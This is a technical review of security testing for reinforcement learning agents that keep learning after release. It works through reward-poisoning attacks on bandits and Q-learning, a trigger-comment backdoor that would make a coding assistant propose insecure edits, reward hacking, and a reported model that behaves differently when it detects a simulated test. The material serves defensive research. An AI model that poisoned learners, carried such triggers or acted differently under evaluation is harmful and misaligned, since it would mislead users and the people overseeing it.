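# Security and testing of reinforcement learning agents that keep learning in deployment

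## Agents that keep learning after release, and what a security test assumes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make better decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Most developers turn this adjustment off before they release an agent. A few leave it on, so the agent in use may differ from the one that was tested for security before release.

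One example is a coding assistant that works inside a text editor, proposes changes to a programmer's files, and earns a reward when the programmer keeps them. The state is the information the assistant has at a given moment, here the open files, the cursor position and the request. An action is a proposed edit or the choice to propose nothing. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Here it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one moment. An episode, usually the unit of testing, is one run from a starting situation to an end, for instance from a request to the programmer's decision to keep or discard the result.

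The reward determines what the agent learns, sometimes including rules that nobody wrote down. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives an example from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in assistant. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A policy that maximises reward will therefore show only suggestions with at least a one-in-four chance of acceptance, although that threshold appears nowhere in the code. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the same training would push the threshold to one in two, so anyone who can alter the rewards can alter the agent's behaviour without changing the program.

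A reinforcement learning agent acts partly at random while it learns, because if it always took the best action it knew, it would never find out about the others. This randomness, called exploration, makes poisoned training data harder to detect. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, an early survey of security in deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks), point out that ordinary supervised learning draws its training data from a fixed distribution, so defenders can look for poisoned data by checking for a shift in that distribution. In reinforcement learning, exploration shifts the data even without an attacker.

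The learning rule is the procedure that turns experience into changes of the policy. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which rests on this formula:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, π(a|s, θ) for the probability of action a in state s, R for the reward, J for the average reward, and E for the average over actions drawn from the current policy. The rule adjusts the weights to make each action the agent took more likely in proportion to its reward, or less likely if the reward was negative. After a single update, the stored records come from the previous version, so the formula no longer strictly applies to them. Some methods make several small updates from one batch by reweighting the old actions, but the agent eventually needs on-policy data, which is experience produced by the same version that is being updated. For a deployed assistant, this means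 releasing the new version and observing what users do with it. The learning rule therefore favours short intervals between versions, which leaves less time to test each one.

### Frozen, retrained or always learning

Today's language models mostly run with a frozen policy, which does not change after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust the weights in large steps beforehand. A user who tells a chatbot it did a good job does not change them. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, also played its matches with a frozen policy.

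Under periodic retraining, the operator runs a frozen policy until it performs too badly, then trains and releases a new one. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, draw the result as a sawtooth. Performance decays as the world changes, falls to a threshold set by human experts, jumps after retraining and decays again. A continual learner keeps updating its policy for as long as it is in use, without a person deciding when.

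Whether an agent keeps learning can depend on one setting. Behdin and colleagues describe a toy network with 64 weights and a learning rule that moves those weights by some step size after each experience. If the step size shrinks to zero, the network settles on one set of weights and the agent stops learning. If the agent instead learns its own step size, and the step never reaches zero, the weights never settle. The line between continual learning and retraining is less sharp. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining counts as continual learning when the agent triggers it. For a tester, how often the policy changes probably matters more than what triggers the change. If an assistant's policy changes every few hours and a full assessment takes two weeks, the assessed checkpoint is long out of use when the report arrives.

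### One update cycle, and where an outsider can reach it

The steps below follow the order that *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) gives for a coding agent at Cursor. Most of the points of entry come from Behzadan and Munir's list for reinforcement learning agents in general: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the stored experience and the actuators, which carry out the chosen action.

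| Step | In the coding assistant | Where an outsider can act |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The current checkpoint proposes an edit | Files or documents that the assistant reads; software that alters the edit before it reaches the file |
| Collect feedback | The editor records whether the user kept the edit, undid it or complained | Any user account |
| Compute reward | The operator's code turns the records into numbers | False records, or a gap in the scoring rule |
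| Update | The learning rule changes the weights, using a batch of experience | The stored experience, for an attacker who gains access to it |
| Release | The new checkpoint passes an update gate, a set of checks, and replaces the old one | The checks themselves, if an attacker knows what they leave out |

Feedback is the easiest input for an attacker to corrupt. Changing stored experience requires breaking into a server, but anyone with an account can accept bad edits and reject good ones. Under a frozen policy this would affect no other users, but a continual learner uses the feedback to train everyone's assistant. This makes reward poisoning possible, in which an attacker tampers with the feedback so that the agent learns what the attacker wants. Feedback need not come from people. Behzadan and Munir give the example of a vehicle whose reward depends on its distance from a destination,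 as measured by GPS. An attacker who fakes the GPS signal also falsifies the reward, and the vehicle learns to navigate wrongly.

Behzadan and Munir distinguish security from safety by intention. Safety research studies whether an agent learns unacceptable behavior on its own, while security research assumes an adversary. In their example, an attacker disturbs the sensors of a car with a provably safe policy and steers it into a collision. The distinction is harder to maintain for an agent that is still learning, because the agent may find, without an attacker, the same gap in the scoring rule that an attacker could use. This leads to reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high score without achieving the result that the score was meant to measure.

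### What it means never to stop learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem one of continual reinforcement learning "if the best agents never stop learning". The work lies in making "stop" precise. They start from a history, the full sequence of actions and observations so far, and treat an agent as a function from histories to probabilities over actions. They then choose a basis, a set of behaviours on which the agent could settle, such as all possible weight settings of one network. A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each new experience. The agent reaches the basis if there is some history h after which it acts like one member b for good:

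λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every possible continuation h′,

where λ is the agent. A continual learning agent is one that switches among members of the basis and never reaches it. The problem is continual when every best-performing agent is of this sort.

Abel and colleagues' demonstration uses an environment that switches at random among ten small worlds, with a chance of 0.001 at each step and no signal that a switch has happened. Each world has a different best policy. One agent kept its step size at 0.1, while the other let it shrink to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward. As Abel and colleagues say, this is unsurprising, because they built the environment so that no fixed policy could be best. The experiment illustrates the definition but does not show how often real deployments resemble this environment.

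Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. A chatbot with frozen weights that keeps notes on its users has settled from the start if the basis is the set of weight settings, but it may never settle if the basis is a set of behaviours without memory. A tester therefore has to name which part of the system is supposed to stay fixed. The definition also concerns only the long run, so it doesn't limit how fast behaviour changes before then. An agent that settles after one possible history is classed as non-continual even if it would keep changing after all the others. Abel and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent ever reaches a given basis. They expect some special cases to be easier, and a developer who sets the step size to zero already knows the answer.

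### Changes in the world and changes in the policy

Non-stationarity means change over time in the environment, the reward or the agent's own behaviour. Behdin and colleagues name four sources of it after release. First, the agent's own actions can change what it encounters later, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes. Second, the environment can change for outside reasons, such as seasons, worn hardware or new regulations. Third, goals can change when the people in charge revise what they reward. Fourth, the agent encounters novel situations that its finite training did not include, some of them rare and very harmful, which it may treat as impossible. Novelty can arise even when the world has not changed, as when an assistant encounters a decades-old programming language that was absent from its training.

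An agent's environment can change while its policy stays frozen. For example, a coding assistant's edits may get worse because a library has a new version, with no change in the policy. If the edits get worse on files that have not changed, the policy is different. Production statistics alone mix these two effects. To separate them, an operator can run the old and new checkpoints on the same stored states and compare the probabilities they give to each action.

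Changes in the policy and changes in the environment can also cause each other. Suppose programmers tend to keep edits that use a certain library. The learning rule makes such edits more likely, so more projects come to contain the library, it fits more of the states the assistant encounters, and the reward for proposing it rises again. If the library has a security flaw, the flaw spreads without an attacker. A policy can also keep changing in a stationary environment, because each update relies on a limited and partly random sample. Sometimes this helps. Behdin and colleagues cite 2007 work by Sutton and others in which the environment was stationary, but an agent that kept adjusting outperformed one that converged because the agent's observations left out part of the situation.

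### The assumptions of a static assessment

A static assessment tests the security of one checkpoint, and people then apply the result to the deployed system. This assumes that the agent and its environment stay fixed, and that the test inputs resemble those the agent receives in deployment.

Continued learning breaks the assumption that the tested artefact is fixed. *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion column in Mint, points out that a test before release then shows only what the model could do on the day of the test. Freezing the policy would restore only this assumption, and Behdin and colleagues dispute that freezing makes an agent safer overall.

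Even a frozen policy faces a changing environment, because libraries, users and attackers change regardless of what the assistant does. Learning adds the loop described above, in which a change in the world alters the policy, which then changes the world further.

Test inputs often differ from real use, even when the agent doesn't learn after release. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then behaves differently. He gives no figures, but his remark points to a real difficulty, which is that accurate results from a test may not hold in use. Continual learning widens this gap because the agent's training follows real users' requests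 while the test set stays fixed. The policy can change most on inputs that the test set doesn't cover.

A security test could still have a fixed target if it tested the whole agent, including its learning rule, instead of a checkpoint. Abel and colleagues treat the agent as a single function of its history, and that function stays the same when the weights change. However, each test input would then be a whole deployment history instead of a single episode. With only two possible actions and two possible observations, there are 4ᵗ histories of length t, which is more than a trillion after twenty steps. No tester can try them all, so testers would have to generalize from a sample of histories or prove something about the learning rule.

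Behzadan and Munir described part of this problem in 2018. Their list of open challenges includes, under "online adjustment", agents that learn behaviour induced by an adversary during deployment. Restarting the training would remove the behaviour but would be inefficient, so they would often prefer to correct the agent as it learns. They judged methods for detecting such misbehaviour and correcting it with little disruption to be "generally unexplored". They suggested starting with ways to find the smallest set of perturbations that moves a policy to a desired one, and to trace how much each stored experience contributed to what the agent learned. Newer work also treats deployment as a weak point. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, names two pitfalls that remain even when modelling, training and evaluation are sound: assumptions that cannot be met in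 practice, and non-stationarity.

Four kinds of evidence help show how far anyone can test such agents. Mathematical results hold for every agent that meets their conditions, so they can rule things out, but a proof cannot establish that a given coding assistant meets those conditions. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, because the experimenter can run the same learner with and without an attacker. Many use games or small simulations, though, and the size of an effect there may not carry over to deployed agents. Reports from systems in use cover real users at real scale, but the operators usually write them and choose what to publish. Laws, guidance and assurance documents set out what an operator must do or argue, but only experiments or field reports can show whether those steps would catch a policy that has gone wrong.

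## Theory: how long a test result stays valid

A test of one checkpoint gives an upper limit on how often that checkpoint fails. Suppose a tester runs the coding assistant through n independent episodes and finds no security failure, such as an edit that exposes a password. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5%. The limit is therefore the p that solves

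(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 clean episodes support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and a tester who follows this rule makes a false claim at most one time in twenty. An assistant that handles a million requests a day could satisfy the claim and still fail on almost 1,000 of them. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the same formula for small drug trials and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no patient had a bad reaction.

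*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, points out that the rule also works for subgroups. This matters more in security than in medicine. If only 30 of the 3,000 episodes involve a certain library, the limit for that library is about 10%. The tester can't claim a lower limit against an attacker who can choose the library.

### What survives an update

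The 0.1% limit belongs to the checkpoint that the tester ran. After an update, the tester can repeat the test or work out how far the failure rate could have moved. Working it out requires a measure of how much two policies differ. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the policies give to each action in one state:

D(s) = ½ Σ |π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)|, summed over all actions a.

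Suppose the old checkpoint proposes edit A with probability 0.70, edit B with probability 0.20 and no edit with probability 0.10, and the new checkpoint's probabilities are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The distance between them is ½(0.05 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.05, so the probability of any action or group of actions has risen by at most 5 percentage points.

Write d for the largest such distance in any state. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use this worst-state distance to show when an update is sure to improve an agent's average reward, and one step of their proof also answers the tester's question. The step is a coupling, which means running two random processes on shared random numbers so that they agree as often as possible. Two policies at distance d can share random numbers in such a way that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − d.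 Start both in the same situation and give the environment shared random numbers too. As long as the policies have chosen the same actions, they are in the same state, so the chance that they never part during H steps is at least (1 − d)ᴴ. If they never part, the two episodes are identical, and either both fail or neither does. The probability of a failure, or of any other event in the episode, can therefore change by at most

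1 − (1 − d)ᴴ ≤ H × d.

If episodes last H = 200 steps and an update has d = 0.0005, meaning it shifts at most 0.05 percentage points of action probability in any state, then H × d = 0.1. The failure rate may have risen by up to 10 percentage points (9.5 by the exact expression), so if the old checkpoint's rate was below 0.1%, its successor's is only guaranteed to be below 10.1%. To guarantee a rate below 0.2% without a new test, d would have to be at most 0.000005.

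An update can reach this limit. Suppose the old checkpoint never makes an edit that exposes a password, and the new one makes such an edit with probability 0.0005 in every state. A 200-step episode then has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one such edit, although a reviewer checking single actions would find only one in 2,000.

If each of k updates moves the policy by at most d in every state, the policy ends up at most k × d from the tested checkpoint, and the failure rate can rise by up to k × H × d. The table gives this possible rise in percentage points for the same H and d.

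| Updates since the test | Simple limit, k × H × d | Exact limit, 1 − (1 − kd)ᴴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 50 | 39.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 63.3 |
| 20 | 100 (no information) | 86.6 |

At one update every two hours, the simple limit reaches 100 points in less than a day.

These figures describe a worst case. To reach them, an update has to shift probability towards a harmful action in every state, and later updates have to push in the same direction. Ordinary updates may also lower the failure rate, and changes in random directions partly cancel out, so the distance would grow roughly with the square root of k. Experiments have to measure how fast real policies move.

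The result also depends on what counts as a step. A language model chooses each token (a short piece of text) separately, so a single 200-token edit is an episode with H = 200. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate a related limit on the error in predicting how much an update improves the average reward. For a 4,096-token answer, the classical limit, which grows with the square of the length, allows an error of 1,677 on a task whose reward can't exceed 1. Their sharper formulas reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 with extra information about total variation, but even 4.1 is several times the range of the reward.

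### Why limits on update size do not close the gap

Developers already limit the size of updates, mainly to keep training stable. The standard method for language models is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO divides each recorded action's new probability by its old one. It then applies clipping, which stops an action from contributing to the update once the reward has pushed this ratio outside a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2.

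Clipping depends on the probability ratio for one recorded action, whereas total variation distance depends on the probabilities of all actions available in the state. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the two measures can differ. An action whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which is inside the clipping range, although 19 percentage points have moved to other actions. An action that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, although only about one percentage point has moved. Qi and colleagues treat the one-point shift as negligible, which is reasonable for training but not for security. If the rare action exposes a password and has the same probability at each of 200 steps, the chance of at least one exposure during the episode rises from 2% to 87%.

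Clipping does not reliably keep even the ratio within its limits. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found ratios above 4 on almost all their benchmark tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. This happens mainly because all actions share one set of weights. Clipping removes an action's own contribution to the update, but the contributions of other actions still change the weights and can push that action's ratio further past the limit. Across a million samples, Wang and colleagues found the condition for such a push in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

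They also prove that policies can differ greatly while the ratio stays in range. For example, if the assistant has three options in some state and the recorded one keeps its probability of 0.50, the ratio is exactly 1. The update can still lower the probability of a safe alternative from 0.49 to almost 0 and raise that of an insecure one from 0.01 to almost 0.50.

Other methods limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, which is the average, over the old policy's actions, of the logarithm of each action's old probability divided by its new one. Schulman and colleagues' theory requires this limit in every state. They call that impractical because it means one constraint per state, so they limit the average divergence over visited states instead. In their experiments, this worked about as well as limiting the maximum, but they measured performance on simulated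 robots and video games, with no attacker choosing the states.

A limit on the average KL divergence gives ordinary users some protection. The coupling argument also works with the average total variation distance over the states that the old policy visits, so the failure rate for the same mix of requests can change by at most H times that average. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that this average distance is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. The resulting guarantee is weak at practical KL limits. A limit of 0.01 ensures only that the average distance is below about 0.07, which for H = 200 gives a bound of 14, and any bound above 1 is uninformative because a failure rate cannot change by more than 1. Ensuring an average distance of 0.0005 requires a KL limit of 0.0000005.

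An attacker, however, can choose requests that are rare in normal use. Li and colleagues prove that a limit on the average KL divergence, however small, does not limit the maximum. In their proof, the policy changes in only one situation, which occurs with probability p. The KL divergence is 1 in that situation and 0 everywhere else, so the average shrinks towards zero as p does, while the maximum stays at 1. For the coding assistant, the situation might be a file that contains a certain odd comment. A divergence of 1 is enough to turn a policy that always proposes the secure edit into one that proposes an insecure edit 63% of the time. If the comment appears in one request in a million, the overall failure rate barely changes and a suite of 3,000 episodes will almost certainly miss the problem, but an attacker who knows about the comment can put it in every file.

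Newer training methods narrow this gap but don't close it. Qi and colleagues replace the ratio with a direct estimate of the distance in each visited state. Li and colleagues discard a whole training sequence if any step exceeds the limit. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the limit to a token's position, because an early shift affects everything the model writes afterwards. But all these checks run on sequences from the training batch, so they don't cover situations absent from it.

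They also compare the new policy with the one that produced the batch, so the distance from the tested checkpoint can keep growing. An operator could instead measure from the tested checkpoint and forbid any update that moves the policy too far from it. That would preserve the test result but prevent most further learning. Behdin and colleagues note that one may count an agent as having stopped learning if it stays within a small distance of one policy.

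### The learning rule as the object to test

The learning rule, unlike the checkpoint, stays the same while the agent learns, so a lasting security claim has to be about the rule and the histories it may meet. Behdin and colleagues write the rule as a function, here U, from histories to probabilities over policies. If h is the history up to release and h′ is whatever happens afterwards, the claim is:

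failure rate of U(hh′) ≤ limit, for every h′ that can occur.

The H × d limit can support a claim of this kind if the developer can prove that the rule never moves the policy by more than d in any state. The limit then holds for every history, including one that an attacker has written.

Without such a proof, the tester can still use the 3/n rule, but must treat a whole deployment as one trial. The tester runs n separate copies of the agent, lets each one learn for, say, a month of simulated use, and counts a copy as failed if its policy breaks the security requirement at any point. Thirty copies with no failures support the claim that the probability of failure over that period is below 10%, and a claim of below 0.1% would take 3,000. Replaying one recorded history from real use takes less work but covers much less. Because the learning rule is partly random, even that single history can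 lead to different policies.

Such a test also needs a source of histories. Recorded or simulated users supply ordinary histories, and the result applies only to histories from that source. An attacker who can write part of the history can produce different ones. With just 20 accept-or-reject responses, the attacker can choose among 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of feedback, in addition to choosing the requests. Some of these patterns would almost never arise by chance, since ordinary users rarely accept the same broken edit 20 times in a row. The tester needs the failure rate under the most damaging pattern, averaged only over the events that the attacker can't control, but a random sample of ordinary deployments puts no upper limit on that rate.

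An attacker who can influence many updates can also try to push them all in one direction, which makes the worst case over k updates more plausible. Behdin and colleagues argue for continual learning only in deployments whose reward signal "can be trusted", so their argument does not cover this situation.

### Reusing one test suite

An operator who checks every update will probably reuse the same test suite, because good test episodes are expensive to build. Suppose the suite has 3,000 episodes and every candidate checkpoint has a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 episodes. If the operator tests 20 candidates and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes them all. The operator releases that one and claims a failure rate below 0.1%, although the true rate of every candidate is 0.1%.

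If the operator fixes the number of candidates in advance, the correction is simple. Allowing each candidate a twentieth of the original 5% error raises the limit from 3/n to about 6/n. Adaptive reuse, in which earlier results influence later candidates, is harder to correct for. For example, an engineer sees which episodes failed and adjusts the reward or the training data until they pass. The test suite is then part of the training, and in the extreme case the policy has learned to behave well only on those 3,000 episodes.

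Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a way to use one set of test data many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls access to a holdout, data that the analyst never sees directly. For an update gate, the holdout would be a secret release suite, and the engineers would have a separate development suite. Thresholdout compares a candidate's average score on the two suites. If the scores nearly agree, it returns the development score, which reveals very little about the secret suite. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the secret score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget B. Once the budget is used up, it returns no more scores.

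The guarantee rests on differential privacy, a limit on how much any single record can affect the output. Engineers who can learn very little about any single episode can't tailor a policy to it. Thresholdout's privacy parameter is 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ sets the size of the noise and n is the number of episodes. A smaller value means a stronger guarantee. The method is a poor fit for rare failures because they require low noise, which takes many episodes. With n = 3,000, B = 20 and σ = 0.05, the parameter is 0.27, but noise of about 5 percentage points hides the difference between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 1%. Reducing the noise to a hundredth of that with the same budget and privacy would take 300,000 episodes. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) use a simpler method for robot policies. They draw fresh test episodes for each decision and don't reuse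 the results, so the number of episodes needed grows with the number of attempts.

### Where the assumptions fail

The 3/n limit holds only if the episodes are independent and each one is judged correctly. A suite of 3,000 episodes built from 100 templates may provide little more information than 100 independent episodes, for which the limit is 3%. If the checker detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles.

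The H × d limit assumes an unchanged environment. If the environment's response to an action also shifts by up to e in total variation at each step, for instance because a library was updated, the limit becomes H × (d + e). Even if nobody has changed the weights, d may not be zero. Li and colleagues point out that the software that trains a model and the software that runs it for users compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In models that send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used. In Li and colleagues' illustration, a token has probability 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. A tester should therefore run the checkpoint on the software that will serve users.

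The largest obstacle is that nobody can compute d over every state for a large network. An operator can measure the distance on stored requests and on inputs designed to resemble an attack, but the largest value found this way is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Measurements can still show what the formulas leave open, such as how far a typical update moves the policy and whether successive updates move it in the same direction. They can also show which actions gain or lose probability. This matters because two edits that differ only in a variable name count as different actions, so an update can produce a large distance without making the assistant less secure.

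## Theory: when an attacker can steer a learner through its rewards

Researchers can calculate how much false reward an attacker needs to make some simple learners adopt a policy of the attacker's choice. In many environments, the amount is tiny compared with the number of episodes. In others, at least some learners don't adopt the policy unless the attacker supplies false reward in nearly every episode.

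### The attacker's budget

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, place the attacker between the environment and the learner. At every step the attacker sees the state, the learner's action and the reward r, and can replace r with another number r̂ before the learner receives it. The attacker can't change the state or the action. The cost of the attack is the total alteration over T episodes:

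C = Σ |r − r̂|, summed over every step of every episode.

The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy in nearly all episodes. For the coding assistant, that policy might be to propose a particular insecure library whenever a file needs encryption.

This attacker is stronger than an ordinary user, who sees only their own requests. An attack that fails with this much access also fails for a weaker attacker, but an ordinary user may be unable to carry out one that succeeds. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary users can poison a language model, and a later section covers them.

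Regret is the expected reward of the best fixed policy minus that of the learner's policies, summed over all T episodes. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per episode approaches zero. An attack has sublinear cost if C, its total alteration to the rewards, grows more slowly than T. A cost of √T, for example, is 1,000 over a million episodes and 10,000 over a hundred million, so the average alteration per episode falls from 0.001 to 0.0001.

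### Why good learners are cheap to mislead

A no-regret learner has to stop trying actions that look bad, or it would keep losing reward. An attacker who makes a good action look bad therefore needs to alter rewards only while the learner still tries that action.

Suppose the assistant chooses between two edits in one recurring situation. Edit A, the attacker's target, has a true mean reward of 0.2, and edit B has 0.8. The learner uses UCB1, a standard algorithm that picks the action with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus, which shrinks as the learner tries that action more often. Whenever the learner picks B, the attacker lowers the reward by 0.7 on average, so B appears to have a mean of 0.1. B now looks worse than A by a gap of 0.1. By the standard bound for UCB1, the expected number of times the learner tries the worse-looking action in T rounds is at most (leaving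 out a small constant)

8 ln T / gap² = 8 × 13.8 / 0.01 ≈ 11,000 for T = 1,000,000.

These alterations, at 0.7 each, total about 7,700. The attacker changes the reward in 1.1% of rounds, and the learner picks the worse edit in the other 98.9%. Over ten million rounds, the total rises only to about 9,000.

Larger alterations can reduce the total change an attacker has to make to the rewards. If the attacker lowers B's mean to 0, the gap doubles to 0.2, and about 2,800 alterations totaling 2,200 are enough. Lifting A from 0.2 to 0.9 would also put it ahead by 0.1, but the attacker would have to add 0.7 every time the learner picked A, or about 690,000 over a million rounds. Jun, Ma and colleagues make the same comparison in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) and conclude that an efficient attacker lowers the alternatives' rewards and leaves the target's reward alone.

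Most of the alterations can come early, since the bound allows 7,400 of the 11,000 in the first 10,000 rounds. If the learner tried B as often as the bound permits, it would try B only about once in 1,250 rounds by the end, so an operator who audited only recent feedback would find few altered rewards.

Constant exploration forces the attacker to change more rewards but doesn't prevent the attack. Many continual learners need such exploration because the best action may change. If a learner makes a tenth of its choices at random, it tries B in 5% of rounds forever, and the attacker must alter rewards by a total of about 35,000 per million rounds. This total grows in proportion to T and is no longer sublinear, but the attacker may still be able to change one reward in twenty.

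### From one decision to long episodes

The example is a bandit problem, in which there is only one situation and an action affects only its own reward. It also assumes that the attacker knows each action's true mean reward. Jun and colleagues show that the attacker does not need this knowledge. Their attack estimates the means from the rewards seen so far, and lowers each reward of a non-target action just enough to keep that action's average below a cautious estimate of the target's mean. Against UCB, and against a learner whose random exploration declines over time, the total change to the rewards still grows only with the logarithm of T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduces this to the square root of the logarithm for UCB and proves the first lower bound on the total change an attack needs.

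In longer episodes, an action also affects which states come next. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study Q-learning, which keeps a table of these values and discounts rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. They limit the size of each alteration to Δ and leave the total free. Their results give two thresholds:

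- If Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest lead that the best action has over the next best in any state, the learner eventually finds the correct policy, whatever the attacker does.
- If Δ is above (1 + γ)/2 times the largest lead that a non-target action has over the target action, the attacker can enforce the target policy in all but a finite number of rounds.

With γ = 0.9 and every lead equal to 1, the learner is safe from alterations smaller than 0.05, and the attacker can win with alterations larger than 0.95. The outcome is undecided in the wide range between these thresholds. The thresholds suggest that designing rewards so that good actions lead by a large margin would be a defence. Zhang and colleagues also find that an attacker who watches the learner's table and adapts can succeed much faster than one who fixes the alterations in advance. The number of steps the adaptive attacker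 needs grows polynomially with the number of states instead of exponentially, provided the attacker targets few states and can make larger alterations.

Real reward signals often have a fixed range. Cursor's assistant, for instance, can receive no less than −0.25 for a suggestion. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when rewards must stay between 0 and 1, altering them is not always enough to steer the learner. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the attacker's target policy starts with edit A. Edit A earns 0.1 and usually leads to a hard file, where the target policy earns another 0.1. One time in ten it leads to an easy file, where the target policy earns 0.9. Edit B always leads to the easy file. Even if the attacker cuts B's own reward to 0, the minimum, B is still worth 0.9, against 0.28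 for A. The attacker could also cut the 0.9, but a learner that followed the target policy would still reach the easy file in a tenth of all episodes, and the attacker would have to alter the reward each time.

Rangi and colleagues show that the attacker can overcome this limit by also replacing the learner's actions before they take effect. The total amount of tampering needed is then of order √T against any learner whose regret grows at the best possible rate. If rewards have no fixed range, altering rewards alone is enough, and the tampering needed is of the same order.

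### A test for whether an environment resists

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues combine these separate results into one test for linear MDPs, a class of environments. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a linear MDP, a list of d numbers φ(s, a), called features, describes each action a in each state s. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s, a)·θ, with one set of weights θ for each step of the episode. The probabilities of the next state are also linear in the features. Because actions share weights, experience with one action changes the learner's estimates for others, so an attacker can't always make one action look bad without affecting the target.

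The test looks for altered weights θ† that put the target policy ahead by the largest possible margin ε, under three constraints:

1. In every state that the target policy reaches, the target action's Q-value under the altered rewards exceeds that of every other action by at least ε.
2. In those states, the target action keeps its original reward, so the attacker pays nothing when the learner follows the target.
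3. The altered weights are no longer, as a vector, than √d, which is also the limit for the true weights.

This is a convex quadratic program, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve reliably. Let ε* be the largest margin. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the environment is attackable for this target policy if and only if ε* > 0. "Attackable" means that for every no-regret learner, some attack with sublinear cost makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes.

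The proof that a positive margin permits an attack generalises the two-edit example. When the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker replaces its rewards with ones generated from θ†, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Each departure appears to the learner to lose at least ε*, so the number of departures is at most the regret divided by ε*. Each alteration has a limited size, so their total size grows no faster than the regret.

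For a negative margin, the proof uses LSVI-UCB, a learner that fits its weights by least squares and adds a bonus for exploration. Suppose a sublinear attack succeeded. The learner would then take the target actions a number of times proportional to T, while the total alteration grew more slowly. The effect of the alterations on its estimates for those actions would therefore shrink to zero, leaving the estimates close to the true values. Since the learner would still choose the target actions, its fitted weights would give a solution to the program with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts ε* < 0. A separate argument covers ε* = 0. The proof needs a version of LSVI-UCB that pulls its weights towards zero more strongly than usual, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that this version is still a no-regret learner.

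The smallest resistant case has one state, one feature and two actions. The feature is 0.5 for the target and 1 for its rival, and the true weight is 0.6, so the rewards are 0.3 and 0.6. Keeping the target's reward at 0.3 fixes the weight at 0.6, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The rival's reward then stays at 0.6, and ε* = 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. If the attacker reports low rewards for the rival anyway, the unaltered rewards from the target keep pulling the estimated weight back up. To make the target look better, the attacker would have to turn the weight negative by lowering the target's average reward to about zero or below. That means changing the reward by at least 0.3 in almost every round, or by a total of some 300,000 over a million rounds.

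This protection depends on both the environment and the learner. UCB1 ignores the shared feature because it keeps a separate average for each action. In the same environment, an attacker could mislead UCB1 by lowering the rival's reward to 0, changing rewards by a total of about 740 over a million rounds. A negative ε* guarantees only that some no-regret learner resists the attack, and the proof constructs one. An operator whose assistant learns by policy gradient therefore can't assume that it will resist.

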